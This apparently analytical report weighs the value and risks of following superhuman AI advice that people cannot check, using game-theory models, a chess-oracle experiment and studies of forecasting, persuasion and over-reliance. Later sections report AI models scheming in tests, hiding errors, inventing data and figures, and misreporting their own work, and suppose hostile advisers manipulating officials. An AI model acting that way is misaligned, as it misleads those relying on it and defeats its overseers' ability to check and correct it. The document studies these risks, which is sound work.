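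The remaining assumption is that the adviser does not adapt to the listener. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reliable predictor who puts money into one of two boxes, from which a person then chooses. If she predicts that the person will first look out of the window to see whether it is raining, she puts $1 in the black box. Otherwise she puts $2 in the white box. If her predictions are right, people who look will realise that she expected it, take the black box and get $1. People who don't look, and who think the two predictions equally likely, will take the white box and get $2. Being the kind of person who doesn't look therefore earns $1 more, even though looking is free.

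An AI system that has learned how people respond to its advice could be like the predictor. If its goal is to get a particular policy adopted, it may give one forecast to a ministry that follows its advice and a different one to a ministry that doesn't. Years of accurate forecasts that nobody acted on would then be weak evidence that its forecasts will stay accurate once a ministry starts to act on them.

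### Committing to ignore the advice

If an adviser can adapt its behaviour to the listener's policy, the listener can sometimes gain from a policy that looks wasteful. A government that never pays ransoms gives kidnappers less reason to take its citizens, even though paying might be the best response to any one kidnapping. Likewise, an adviser has no reason to mislead a ministry that will ignore its advice.

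Suppose the adviser gains *m* if it manipulates the ministry successfully, the attempt takes effort *c*, and the ministry acts on its advice with probability *q*. Manipulation is worthwhile only if *qm* is greater than *c*. If the ministry never acts on the advice, *q* is zero and the adviser has no motive to manipulate it, however large *m* is. The ministry also avoids the side effects of attempted manipulation, such as an adviser spending years cultivating the trust of particular officials.

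A small *q* may not be enough to deter an AI system. Human lobbyists spend time and money on each attempt, so they might give up on a ministry that rarely acts on their advice. An AI system can write another misleading report with almost no time or money, and might keep trying even if the ministry acted on only one report in a thousand. So if commitment is the reason for ignoring advice, it favours a strict rule over a lenient one.

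The ministry's commitment to ignore the advice also has to be believable. Once its refusal has made the advice honest, the advice is worth reading, so officials will be tempted to read it. A system that can predict this still has an incentive to mislead them. Privately resolving to ignore the advice is therefore not enough, but a law that keeps it from reaching officials might be.

Even a perfect commitment has a drawback, because honest advice does no good if nobody uses it. One proposal for oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions, tries to keep the advice honest while still using some of it. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) mentions a "counterfactual" oracle, which Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed with a co-author in 2018. This oracle earns a reward only when humans never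 see its answer.

For example, the ministry could ask for forecasts of next winter's infections in a hundred towns, lock away ten at random without reading them, and score only those ten when the winter is over. Because nobody reads the scored forecasts, the system cannot improve its score by influencing anybody. It also cannot tell in advance which ten will be scored, so it does best by forecasting accurately for every town. The ministry can then read the other ninety. This method works only if training has produced a system that pursues the reward. It also requires outcomes that people can score later, so it is slow for thirty-year forecasts and useless for questions in population ethics.

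### Cheap talk and delegation

Most advisers fall somewhere between perfectly faithful and completely hostile. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that an adviser can send without giving anything up and that the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such messages can convey when the adviser's interests differ somewhat from the listener's.

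In the simplest version of their model, the ministry chooses how far to cut antibiotic prescriptions, from 0 (no cut) to 1 (a complete ban). Every cut in that range is equally likely to be the best one, and only the system knows which one is. The ministry's loss is the square of the distance between the cut it makes and the best cut. The system always wants a cut that is larger than the best one by a fixed amount *b*, its bias, and both sides know *b*.

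A ministry that ignores the system does best by choosing 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. A ministry that delegates the decision gets a cut that is always too large by *b*, so it loses *b*². With a bias of 0.1, the loss is only 0.010.

If the ministry listened and believed every exact figure, the system would add 0.1 to the truth. The ministry would expect this and subtract 0.1, and the system would then exaggerate more. The ministry therefore can't believe exact figures, though it may be able to believe vague ones. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser will, in effect, report only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, and the theorem still holds.

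With a bias of 0.1, the system can convey at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The ministry responds with the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. If the best cut is exactly 0.3, the system prefers a cut of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. It prefers the 0.15 response when the best cut is below 0.3 and the 0.65 response when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. The ministry's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the system would always send the higher message, so the ministry learns nothing.

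The table gives the ministry's average loss when the system conveys as much as it can.

| Bias | Ignoring | Listening | Delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Listening is never worse than ignoring here, as one would expect from Good's theorem, because the ministry knows exactly how the system chooses its messages. But delegating the decision to the system is better than listening whenever the messages contain any information. At a bias of 0.27 the messages are worthless, yet the system still makes better decisions than the ministry would alone. Ignoring is better than delegating only when the bias is more than about 0.289.

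Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that people should prefer delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with it, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to their own uncertainty. If the ministry knew so little that the best policy could lie anywhere in a range twice as wide, ignoring the system would lead to a loss of about 0.333, and delegating would be much better even with a bias of 0.3. Dessein's result counts against the blanket rule because people want superhuman advice most on questions where they are very uncertain.

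Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the person who delegates worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. If an official can reject the system's proposals, the system has a reason to propose what the official will accept, even if the facts support something else.

In the model's listening column, the ministry can turn a vague message into a sensible cut of its own. It could not do the same with a detailed plan whose reasoning nobody can follow. It could only ignore the plan or adopt it, and adopting it would be delegating. So the listening column does not apply to most uncheckable advice. For that advice, the relevant comparison is between ignoring and delegating, and in this model ignoring is better only if the adviser is badly biased.

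Nobody knows how biased a superhuman AI is. A real ministry can't tell a bias of 0.01 from one of 0.3, so it can't look up the right row of the table the way the ministry in the model can. There is also no reason to expect an AI's bias to stay within such a narrow range, or to be a preference for slightly more of something that people also want.

Suppose the system is either perfectly faithful or completely hostile, and the ministry does not know which. Delegating to a faithful system causes no loss. A hostile one always picks whichever extreme, no cut or a complete ban, is further from the best policy, so the average loss is 7/12, seven times the loss from ignoring it. By the break-even formula, the ministry should delegate only if it is more than 86 per cent sure that the system is faithful. This figure assumes that the worst the system can do is choose the wrong cut. If it could hide something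 much more harmful in its plan, the break-even probability would approach 100 per cent.

### The chess-oracle proposal

Experiments might also help show how sure a weaker party has to be of a stronger adviser before following its advice. Miller, Yampolskiy, Olle Häggström and Armstrong proposed studying this with chess, where programs are already far better than any human. A player receives advice from a much stronger program, the oracle. A random draw decides whether the oracle wants the player to win or to lose, and the player knows the odds but not the result. The odds of a hostile oracle are high enough that the player would do better by always ignoring it than by always obeying it.

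Miller and colleagues would train four AI players together or in stages: the player that receives advice, a friendly oracle, a hostile oracle and an opponent. They would use the method behind AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The opponent would train separately so it did not learn to exploit the oracle's presence. To test whether the advice influences the player, the experimenters could make it choose a move before it sees the advice, then allow it only to keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggested. Humans could take over as the player once the oracles had learned their roles.

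The important measurement is the probability of a friendly oracle at which the player stops listening altogether. Miller and colleagues say it would be worse news for human safety if the player stopped at 40 per cent than at 20. The break-even formula helps to explain why. Suppose the player wins half its games alone, every game if it obeys a friendly oracle, and no games if it obeys a hostile one. A player who cannot judge moves should then stop listening when the chance of a friendly oracle falls below 50 per cent. A player who still gains from listening down to 20 per cent must be rejecting enough bad moves to make up for the hostile oracles. The gap between 50 and 20 therefore measures how much the weaker player's judgement helps.

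Anyone deciding whether to adopt the blanket rule would want to know how that gap changes as the oracle gets stronger. If the stopping point rose towards 50 per cent, people's own judgement would protect them less as AI advisers improved, and they would need more confidence in an adviser's motives before listening. If it stayed near 20 per cent, the blanket rule would make people reject advice they could use safely even when they thought the adviser was probably hostile.

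A player may listen out of desperation rather than judgement, though. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and only the oracle knows which. A player guessing alone has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, so it should choose the door the oracle names if the oracle is more than 10 per cent likely to be friendly. Similarly, a chess player who is almost certain to lose might as well try the oracle's move. Miller and colleagues suggest tracking the player's estimate of its chances, so that experimenters can tell when it is listening out of desperation.

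Chess also shows why honest advice may be hard to recognise. A hostile oracle can't suggest obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening, so it has to find moves that look good but fail several turns later. A friendly oracle also needs moves that look good to the player, but the best moves in chess can look very strange, so it may offer a weaker move that the player understands. If players did best by following only the advice they could understand, that would support one part of the case for the blanket rule. The experiment could also vary the length of the oracle's messages, whether the player can ask questions, and whether a friendly and a hostile oracle can argue in front of the player.

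Chess results might not carry over to a much more capable adviser. Miller and colleagues admit that their oracles would not prepare people for one that could get its human controllers to act against their own interests. They also warn that developers who had outwitted a chess oracle might wrongly conclude that they could handle something far more dangerous.

Another game shows when an adviser can prove that it is friendly. The player opens two doors, one after the other, and the adviser suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly adviser suggests the door with the great prize first. A hostile adviser would never do so, because it could not do enough harm in the second round to make up for giving the great prize away. A player who finds the great prize by following the first suggestion can therefore trust the second.

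Miller and colleagues then add a trap that does far more harm than the great prize does good, and that works only if the player opens its door second. A hostile oracle will now give away the great prize to lead the player into the trap, so a good first suggestion doesn't show whether the oracle is friendly. The health ministry's system has made accurate forecasts for years, which is good evidence that it is competent. But this record is evidence that the system is friendly only if a hostile one would have been unwilling to give the ministry so much good advice. The more damage the antibiotic decision could do, the more good advice a hostile system would have been willing to give first.

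## Estimating the value given up

People can use the break-even formula to decide whether to follow one piece of advice. Anyone considering the blanket rule also needs to know how much value they would give up by following it over many decisions. A rough estimate is the product of four quantities.

1. Advantage: how much more often the AI picks the better option than the best human judgment does.
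2. Stakes: how much better the better option is.
3. Uncheckable share: the proportion of the advice that people cannot check before they must act.
4. Unrecovered share: the proportion of the benefit that people still lose if they find out later and change course.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the health ministry makes 200 decisions a year, each between two policies, and that the better policy always saves 50 more lives. The experts pick the better policy 70 per cent of the time, and the AI system 80 per cent. The ministry cannot check 40 per cent of the advice before it must decide. Each policy lasts twelve years. If the ministry chose the worse one, it can see this after nine years and switch, but it then recovers only the last three years of the benefit.

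| Step | Calculation | Lives per year of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from following all the advice | 200 × 50 × (0.80 − 0.70) | 1,000 |
| Part that comes from uncheckable advice | 1,000 × 0.40 | 400 |
| Part that switching later does not recover | 400 × 9/12 | 300 |

On these assumptions, the blanket rule results in 300 more deaths for each year of decisions. This estimate depends heavily on the experts' 70 per cent, which should include everything they can do with the system's help while still obeying the rule, such as testing its suggestions in a laboratory. If that help raised them to 76 per cent, the number would fall to 120. The system's 80 per cent already allows for its honest mistakes, so counting them as harm that the rule avoids would count them twice.

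The ministry should estimate its few largest decisions separately, because an average can hide them. Withdrawing the two antibiotics, for example, might save 9,000 lives, as many as 180 of its ordinary decisions combined. The share of the benefit that is never recovered also varies widely. If a drug company spends five years on trials of a drug that doctors would otherwise have used for twenty, patients lose a quarter of the benefit. If a policy decision is due this year but the results take thirty years to appear, waiting for them loses nearly all of the benefit.

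### What people lose by overriding better advice

People already override advice from systems that are better at the task than they are, and researchers have measured how much this worsens their results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, a person and an AI system working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone when the human was stronger at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

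The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 the agents had extracted results from 420 papers. People with AI help did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, that gap means the combination would beat the better of the two only about 40 per cent of the time.

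Neither figure measures the value lost under the blanket rule. The 0.53 includes help that people could check, which the rule allows, and the 0.35 includes tasks on which the human was better than the AI and did worse with its help. The experiments also differ so much that a pooled average is a poor guide to any particular task. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected errors.

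Experiments that record every decision give a more direct measure. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5 per cent of trials. The advice was right in about two-thirds of those cases, so participants would have been right at least 11 percentage points more often if they had followed every recommendation. They had some ability to spot bad advice. In one version of the experiment, they overrode 44 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 32 per cent of the right ones. But because most of the recommendations were right, overriding them still made participants less accurate overall.

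The loss can be much smaller. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in only 3.9 per cent of the cases where it would have helped. They replaced a correct answer of their own with a wrong one from the AI 1.7 per cent of the time. The loss may have been small because people can often recognise the right answer to a factual question once they see it. Teams that were good at answering questions were no better at using the AI, and one of the strongest teams relied on it too little.

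A trial on personal finance is the most like the ministry's situation, because its participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight decisions by each of 455 people, on matters such as credit cards, debt and retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of them clearly better by standard financial principles. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice, which was always sound, and could then change their minds.

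People who rated their own financial skill highly followed the AI's recommendation 38 per cent of the time in the last two decisions, against 73 per cent for everyone else. Some of these refusals did no harm, because the AI sometimes recommended one good option to a person who had already picked the other. But when the self-rated experts had first picked a bad option, they still accepted the correction only 57 per cent of the time early in the session and 41 per cent later on. That decline is based on few observations and could be due to chance.

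Wolczynski and colleagues suspect that the self-rated experts got tired of weighing one recommendation after another. In a second group, the AI made no recommendation on two of the decisions, and self-rated experts adopted 53 per cent of its later recommendations. Something similar may happen in medicine. In an older hospital study their paper cites, radiologists in two of three departments found AI recommendations so demanding to evaluate that they stopped using them.

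The blanket rule therefore gives up less than the table suggests, because people would refuse much of the advice even without it. If officials would have overruled the system in 60 per cent of its disagreements with the experts anyway, and picked those cases no better than chance, the rule accounts for 120 of the 300 lives lost, and the other 180 would have been lost without it. Earlier research also found that people discount advice from other people, typically moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. However, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which cites that finding, reports five experiments in which people readily followed AI advice that was usually wrong.

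### AI forecasters

Forecasting provides the best evidence about advice that people cannot check when they receive it, because people can score short-range forecasts within months.

In September 2026 an AI system won for the first time the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. One man in Texas built the winning system, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the people who enter are not necessarily the best human forecasters, and the tournament only tests forecasts up to four months ahead.

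AI systems seem to have caught up with the best human forecasters but not overtaken them. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions in the spring of 2026. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems could not copy them. The AI team scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had been 20 points behind.

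*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the difference was only 0.26 points by the summer of 2026, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring.

A second comparison uses superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The superforecasters had last answered questions for this benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. Good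 Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems do well on some questions by copying the prediction-market prices supplied with them. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August, including superforecasters as well as AI systems. Dominus (2026) found that none of them could be shown to beat those prices, after allowing for the number of comparisons. A system that matches the market may still be useful to a ministry, but many of the ministry's questions have no market.

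AI forecasters therefore have no proven advantage in accuracy over the best humans, and their forecasts are not yet superhuman advice. They are clearly cheaper and faster, though. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At those prices, the ministry would pay more than $2 million for human forecasts on 200 decisions and perhaps $1,000 for AI ones. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that an AI can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. A ministry that cannot afford superforecasters should compare the AI with its own staff, and it might find that the AI has a large advantage.

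Governments have started to buy these forecasts. Mantic, a British forecasting start-up, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

Even a clear lead in tournaments might not mean that AI systems can advise well on the antibiotics. Most tournament questions ask whether something will happen, but the ministry wants to compare resistance with and without the withdrawal, and it will see only one of those futures. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026 experts still thought AI systems were behind superforecasters on such questions, though they had no good measure of the gap.

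### Whether the advantage extends to unscored advice

All these gains were measured on tasks whose answers were either known to the researchers from the start or became known later. They are good evidence about opaque advice, where people cannot follow the reasoning but eventually see the outcome, and only indirect evidence about advice that nobody will ever score.

The difference could reverse the result in the worked example. The ministry can measure the system's 10-point advantage only on decisions whose outcomes it has seen. If the advantage on the uncheckable decisions were 2.5 points, the value given up would be 75 lives rather than 300. If the system were 5 points worse than the experts on those decisions, the blanket rule would save 150 lives.

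Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a gap of this kind between scored and unscored work. AI agents had already beaten human experts at some research tasks with an automatic score, such as making a small language model train faster. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could also handle research questions with no such score. They took the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who had written the two papers then reviewed the agent's results.

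The agents did almost all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers fixed only one software bug for them. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The main problem was poor judgment about what to pursue. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small and weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside a model, found they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use. The AI reviewers they consulted pointed out many of the faults the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers.

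The study was small, with two questions and five runs, including two pilots. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were so low that bias probably doesn't fully explain them. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

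People discovered the failure because they had reviewers who had spent months on the same questions. This matters for the blanket rule because a ministry without such reviewers would have seen competent engineering and a long paper full of careful caveats, and might easily have assumed the judgment was equally good. An AI system's advantage on scored tasks is therefore weak evidence of an advantage on unscored ones, particularly if its developers improved it by training on automatic scores.

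The same doubt applies to the ministry's experts. Nobody has scored their thirty-year predictions either, and they too may have earned their reputation on easier questions. If neither the AI nor the experts have a record on the question, the ministry does not know which is better and cannot assume the experts' answer is safer just because it comes from humans.

### Costs that nobody can measure

People who ignore moral advice cannot tell whether they lost anything by doing so. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. In the final sample of 572 people, neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. The experimenters could measure whether the advice changed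 the donations, but not whether a larger donation would have been a better decision.

Some people who care about the long-term future claim that most of its value may depend on answering hard moral questions correctly, such as which beings can suffer and what makes a life good. They reason that humanity could become vastly larger and would then repeat any moral mistake on that larger scale. If they are right, even a slight improvement in moral judgment would be worth a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion future lives will go well only if people answer one such question correctly, and that superhuman advice raises the chance of this by one in a thousand. Refusing the advice would then mean a billion fewer good lives on average.

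One reply, which seems right, is that nobody can assume an advantage that nobody has measured. If the advice is as likely to lower the chance by one in a thousand as to raise it by that much, the expected value given up is zero, however many lives are at stake. Large stakes make it more important to know whether the AI is better than people at moral questions, but they are not evidence that it is. Somebody who believes it is better needs separate reasons, such as its ability to consider more arguments and notice more inconsistencies. Those reasons might justify a positive estimate, though probably not a confident one.

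Waiting may also give up less value than the claim suggests. If people took fifty years to find a way to check moral advice, and then followed it for a million years, they would lose only 0.005 per cent of the benefit. This assumes that they eventually find a way and do nothing irreversible in the meantime. If they settled a permanent system of government for other planets during those fifty years, they could lose close to 100 per cent of the benefit.

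The loss from refusing strategic advice can also go unnoticed. If a general rejects an AI's plan for deterrence and keeps twice as many troops as the plan required, he cannot tell from ten years of peace whether he needed the extra ones.

The blanket rule also covers advice about AI safety. Suppose an AI system warns that a developer's new model will behave well in tests but badly after release, and no researcher can follow the system's reasoning. A month's delay would cost the developer $10 million and give it time to prevent the problem, while releasing a dangerous model would cost $10 billion. By the break-even formula, the developer should delay if the warning is more than 0.1 per cent likely to be right. Under the blanket rule, it would release the model on schedule unless it had another reason to wait.

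A developer could also lose better safety methods if an AI invented ones that nobody could verify in time. The results from Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this loss was probably small in mid-2026, since much safety research needs open-ended judgment that the agents lacked. The loss would grow as AI systems improved.

The rule still lets people test an AI's suggestions, so the developer would lose only the warnings for which the AI couldn't suggest a test that would finish in time. Nobody has a record of such warnings to use in estimating how often they would be right.

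## Estimating the harm avoided

The blanket rule also saves lives, because some of the advice the health ministry refuses would have been bad. The system can give bad advice in three ways. It may make an honest error, trying to give the right answer but failing. It may shape its answer to please or persuade, because its training rewarded answers that people accepted. Or it may deliberately deceive people, to hide what it has done or to bring about something they would reject.

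Honest error, a tendency to please and deception could each lead the system to claim that withdrawing the antibiotics won't raise deaths this winter. The ministry could sometimes tell them apart by varying the way it asks. An honest error should stay the same whoever asks, while an answer meant to please should change when the question comes from an official known to oppose withdrawal. A deceptive answer may depend on whether the system expects to be caught, so a system that recognised the test could avoid detection.

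### Honest error

Honest errors seem to be getting rarer, at least where developers can count them. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web (2026), the rate of hallucinations (claims that a model makes up by mistake) fell from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. But developers can measure this rate only on questions whose answers somebody knows, and long arguments can have a high error rate even when single claims have a low one. If the antibiotic recommendation rests on 50 independent claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 61 per cent.

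The earlier estimate that the blanket rule leads to 300 more deaths for each year of decisions allows for honest errors, but not for the possibility that many countries will use the same system. Experts in fifty countries make different mistakes, and each country can learn from the others. If all fifty follow one mistaken recommendation, they withdraw the same drugs in the same year, and no country still uses those drugs to provide a comparison.

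### Answers shaped to please or persuade

A system that only repeated what the ministry's experts already believed would be useless, but it would do little harm, because the ministry would make the same decisions as under the blanket rule. The main danger is extra confidence, because officials who had planned to try the withdrawal in one province might carry it out nationwide once the system's advice matched their own view.

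Persuasion is more dangerous because it can move officials to a policy they would not have chosen. The best evidence of how well AI systems can persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Some talked to an AI system instructed to persuade them, and others talked to human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions.

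The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, but the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations, but they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than it did.

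The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. This supports asking an adviser for a short recommendation without a long explanation. That offers only partial protection, because even with these limits, the AI was as persuasive as a coached champion.

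People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones. So officials who feel they have learned a lot from an AI's explanation have little evidence that it is true.

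The AI also changed behaviour. In the last experiment, each person could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

These experiments measured what AI systems can do when told to persuade, not how often they try to persuade people who only want advice. A change of opinion is also not a harm if the new opinion is better. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about policies they had no power over, whereas health officials would know more and would talk to colleagues before deciding. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed, so prior knowledge protected people slightly.

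The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on a new choice about donating was undetectable after about four and a half months. That is reassuring about elections a year away, but much less so about the antibiotics, because officials who returned to their original view in the autumn would already have withdrawn the drugs.

### Deliberate deception

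AI developers have published evidence, mostly from tests, that their own models deceive people. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for hidden aims, found behaviour consistent with scheming in leading models under controlled conditions. A scheming model conceals that its aims differ from its users'. Training some models to reason about a set of safety principles before acting reduced their covert actions about thirtyfold. OpenAI had no evidence that any model in public use would suddenly start scheming harmfully.

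Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when it tested its own and OpenAI's models in 2025. It found concerning behaviour from all of them in simulated settings but judged none "egregiously misaligned". Both findings come from artificial situations, so a model might behave better in real use than in a test designed to elicit bad behaviour, or worse if it recognised the test and behaved well because of it.

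In September 2026 OpenAI published more specific findings alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, in six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to itself during training to hide errors from its user and invented historical data to cover up its mistakes, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*. In another, an AI agent could not find the figures a user had asked for, so it made some up and presented them as fact.

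The invented figures could count as deception or as pleasing answers, because the agent may have been only trying to give the user what they wanted. The difference matters less to the ministry than the result, which is a table of numbers that nobody measured. The six reports can't show how common such behaviour is. They describe models in training and evaluation, and Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* notes that they are a first set of findings, not a complete account.

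Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying this was because the model fell slightly short of the company's standard for staying within what users had authorised and for how it told users about the work it had done. The Wall Street Journal also reported more deception than in the previous model, including inaccurate accounts of what GPT-6.1 Astra had and had not done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

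Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, writes that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. These results are enough to justify a delay, but a ministry can't use them to estimate how often the model would mislead it. They do show that a newer model can be less honest than an older one, so developers can't assume that deception will decline along with hallucinations as models improve.

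False accounts of its own work are a serious fault in an adviser whose conclusions nobody can check. Suppose the ministry's system reports that it tested the antibiotic recommendation against prescribing data from forty countries. The ministry may find this reassuring, even though it cannot follow the analysis. If the system in fact abandoned the test after four countries, the ministry has lost one of its few grounds for judging the recommendation. A developer can often catch such a lie by comparing the report with a log of what the system did. OpenAI found this problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it.

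A log helps much less against a system that did all the work and then misreported its conclusions. None of these published cases shows an AI system steering a government towards a harmful policy for its own ends. They look more like attempts to hide bad work than planned sabotage. So the findings are good evidence that ministries should expect some dishonesty, but weak evidence about the chance of sabotage. AI agents have also taken unauthorised actions. The blanket rule would not prevent these, because it limits what people believe and not what AI systems can do.

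### How much harm the rule might avoid

The worked example from the last section, in which all the figures are invented, shows how the adviser's motives affect the estimate. The ministry makes 80 decisions a year on which it can't check the system's advice, and its own experts pick the better policy 70 per cent of the time. A hostile system always recommends the worse policy, which leads to 50 more deaths each time the experts would have been right. That is 2,800 more deaths a year, or 2,100 allowing for the ministry discovering its mistakes and changing course. The last row covers the case where a hostile system could instead use one decision to cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people.

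| System | Lives saved by following it, compared with the experts |
|---|---|
| Faithful | 300 |
| Always agrees with the experts | 0 |
| Hostile, in ordinary decisions | −2,100 |
| Hostile, with a chance to cause a disaster | −100,000 |

If the system is either faithful or hostile and can affect only ordinary decisions, the blanket rule saves lives on average when the chance that it is hostile exceeds 12.5 per cent. That threshold falls to about 0.3 per cent if a hostile system could cause the disaster. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives some reason to think that the chance is below 12.5 per cent, but almost no way to tell whether it is above or below 0.3 per cent. Nearly all the harm that the blanket rule might avoid therefore comes from a few decisions that could go disastrously wrong.

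### Whether people can discount advice

A strict rule is easier to defend if people can't reliably discount advice, because a ministry that planned to give the system's advice less weight would then end up following it.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a study published in July 2026, suggests that discounting AI advice is hard. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, which the experimenters had chosen because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

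In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6 per cent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. Across the experiments without payments for accuracy, people were right 27.5 per cent of the time without the AI and 9.2 per cent with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was about 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. People with the AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

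The last three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the fourth of the five experiments, which reminded them of these stakes before every question, people with access to the AI declined 8 per cent of questions, compared with 2 per cent without money at stake. They also consulted the AI less, and their accuracy rose from 11 to 16 per cent. People who had the same stakes but no AI still did much better, declining 41 per cent of the questions and getting 27 per cent right.

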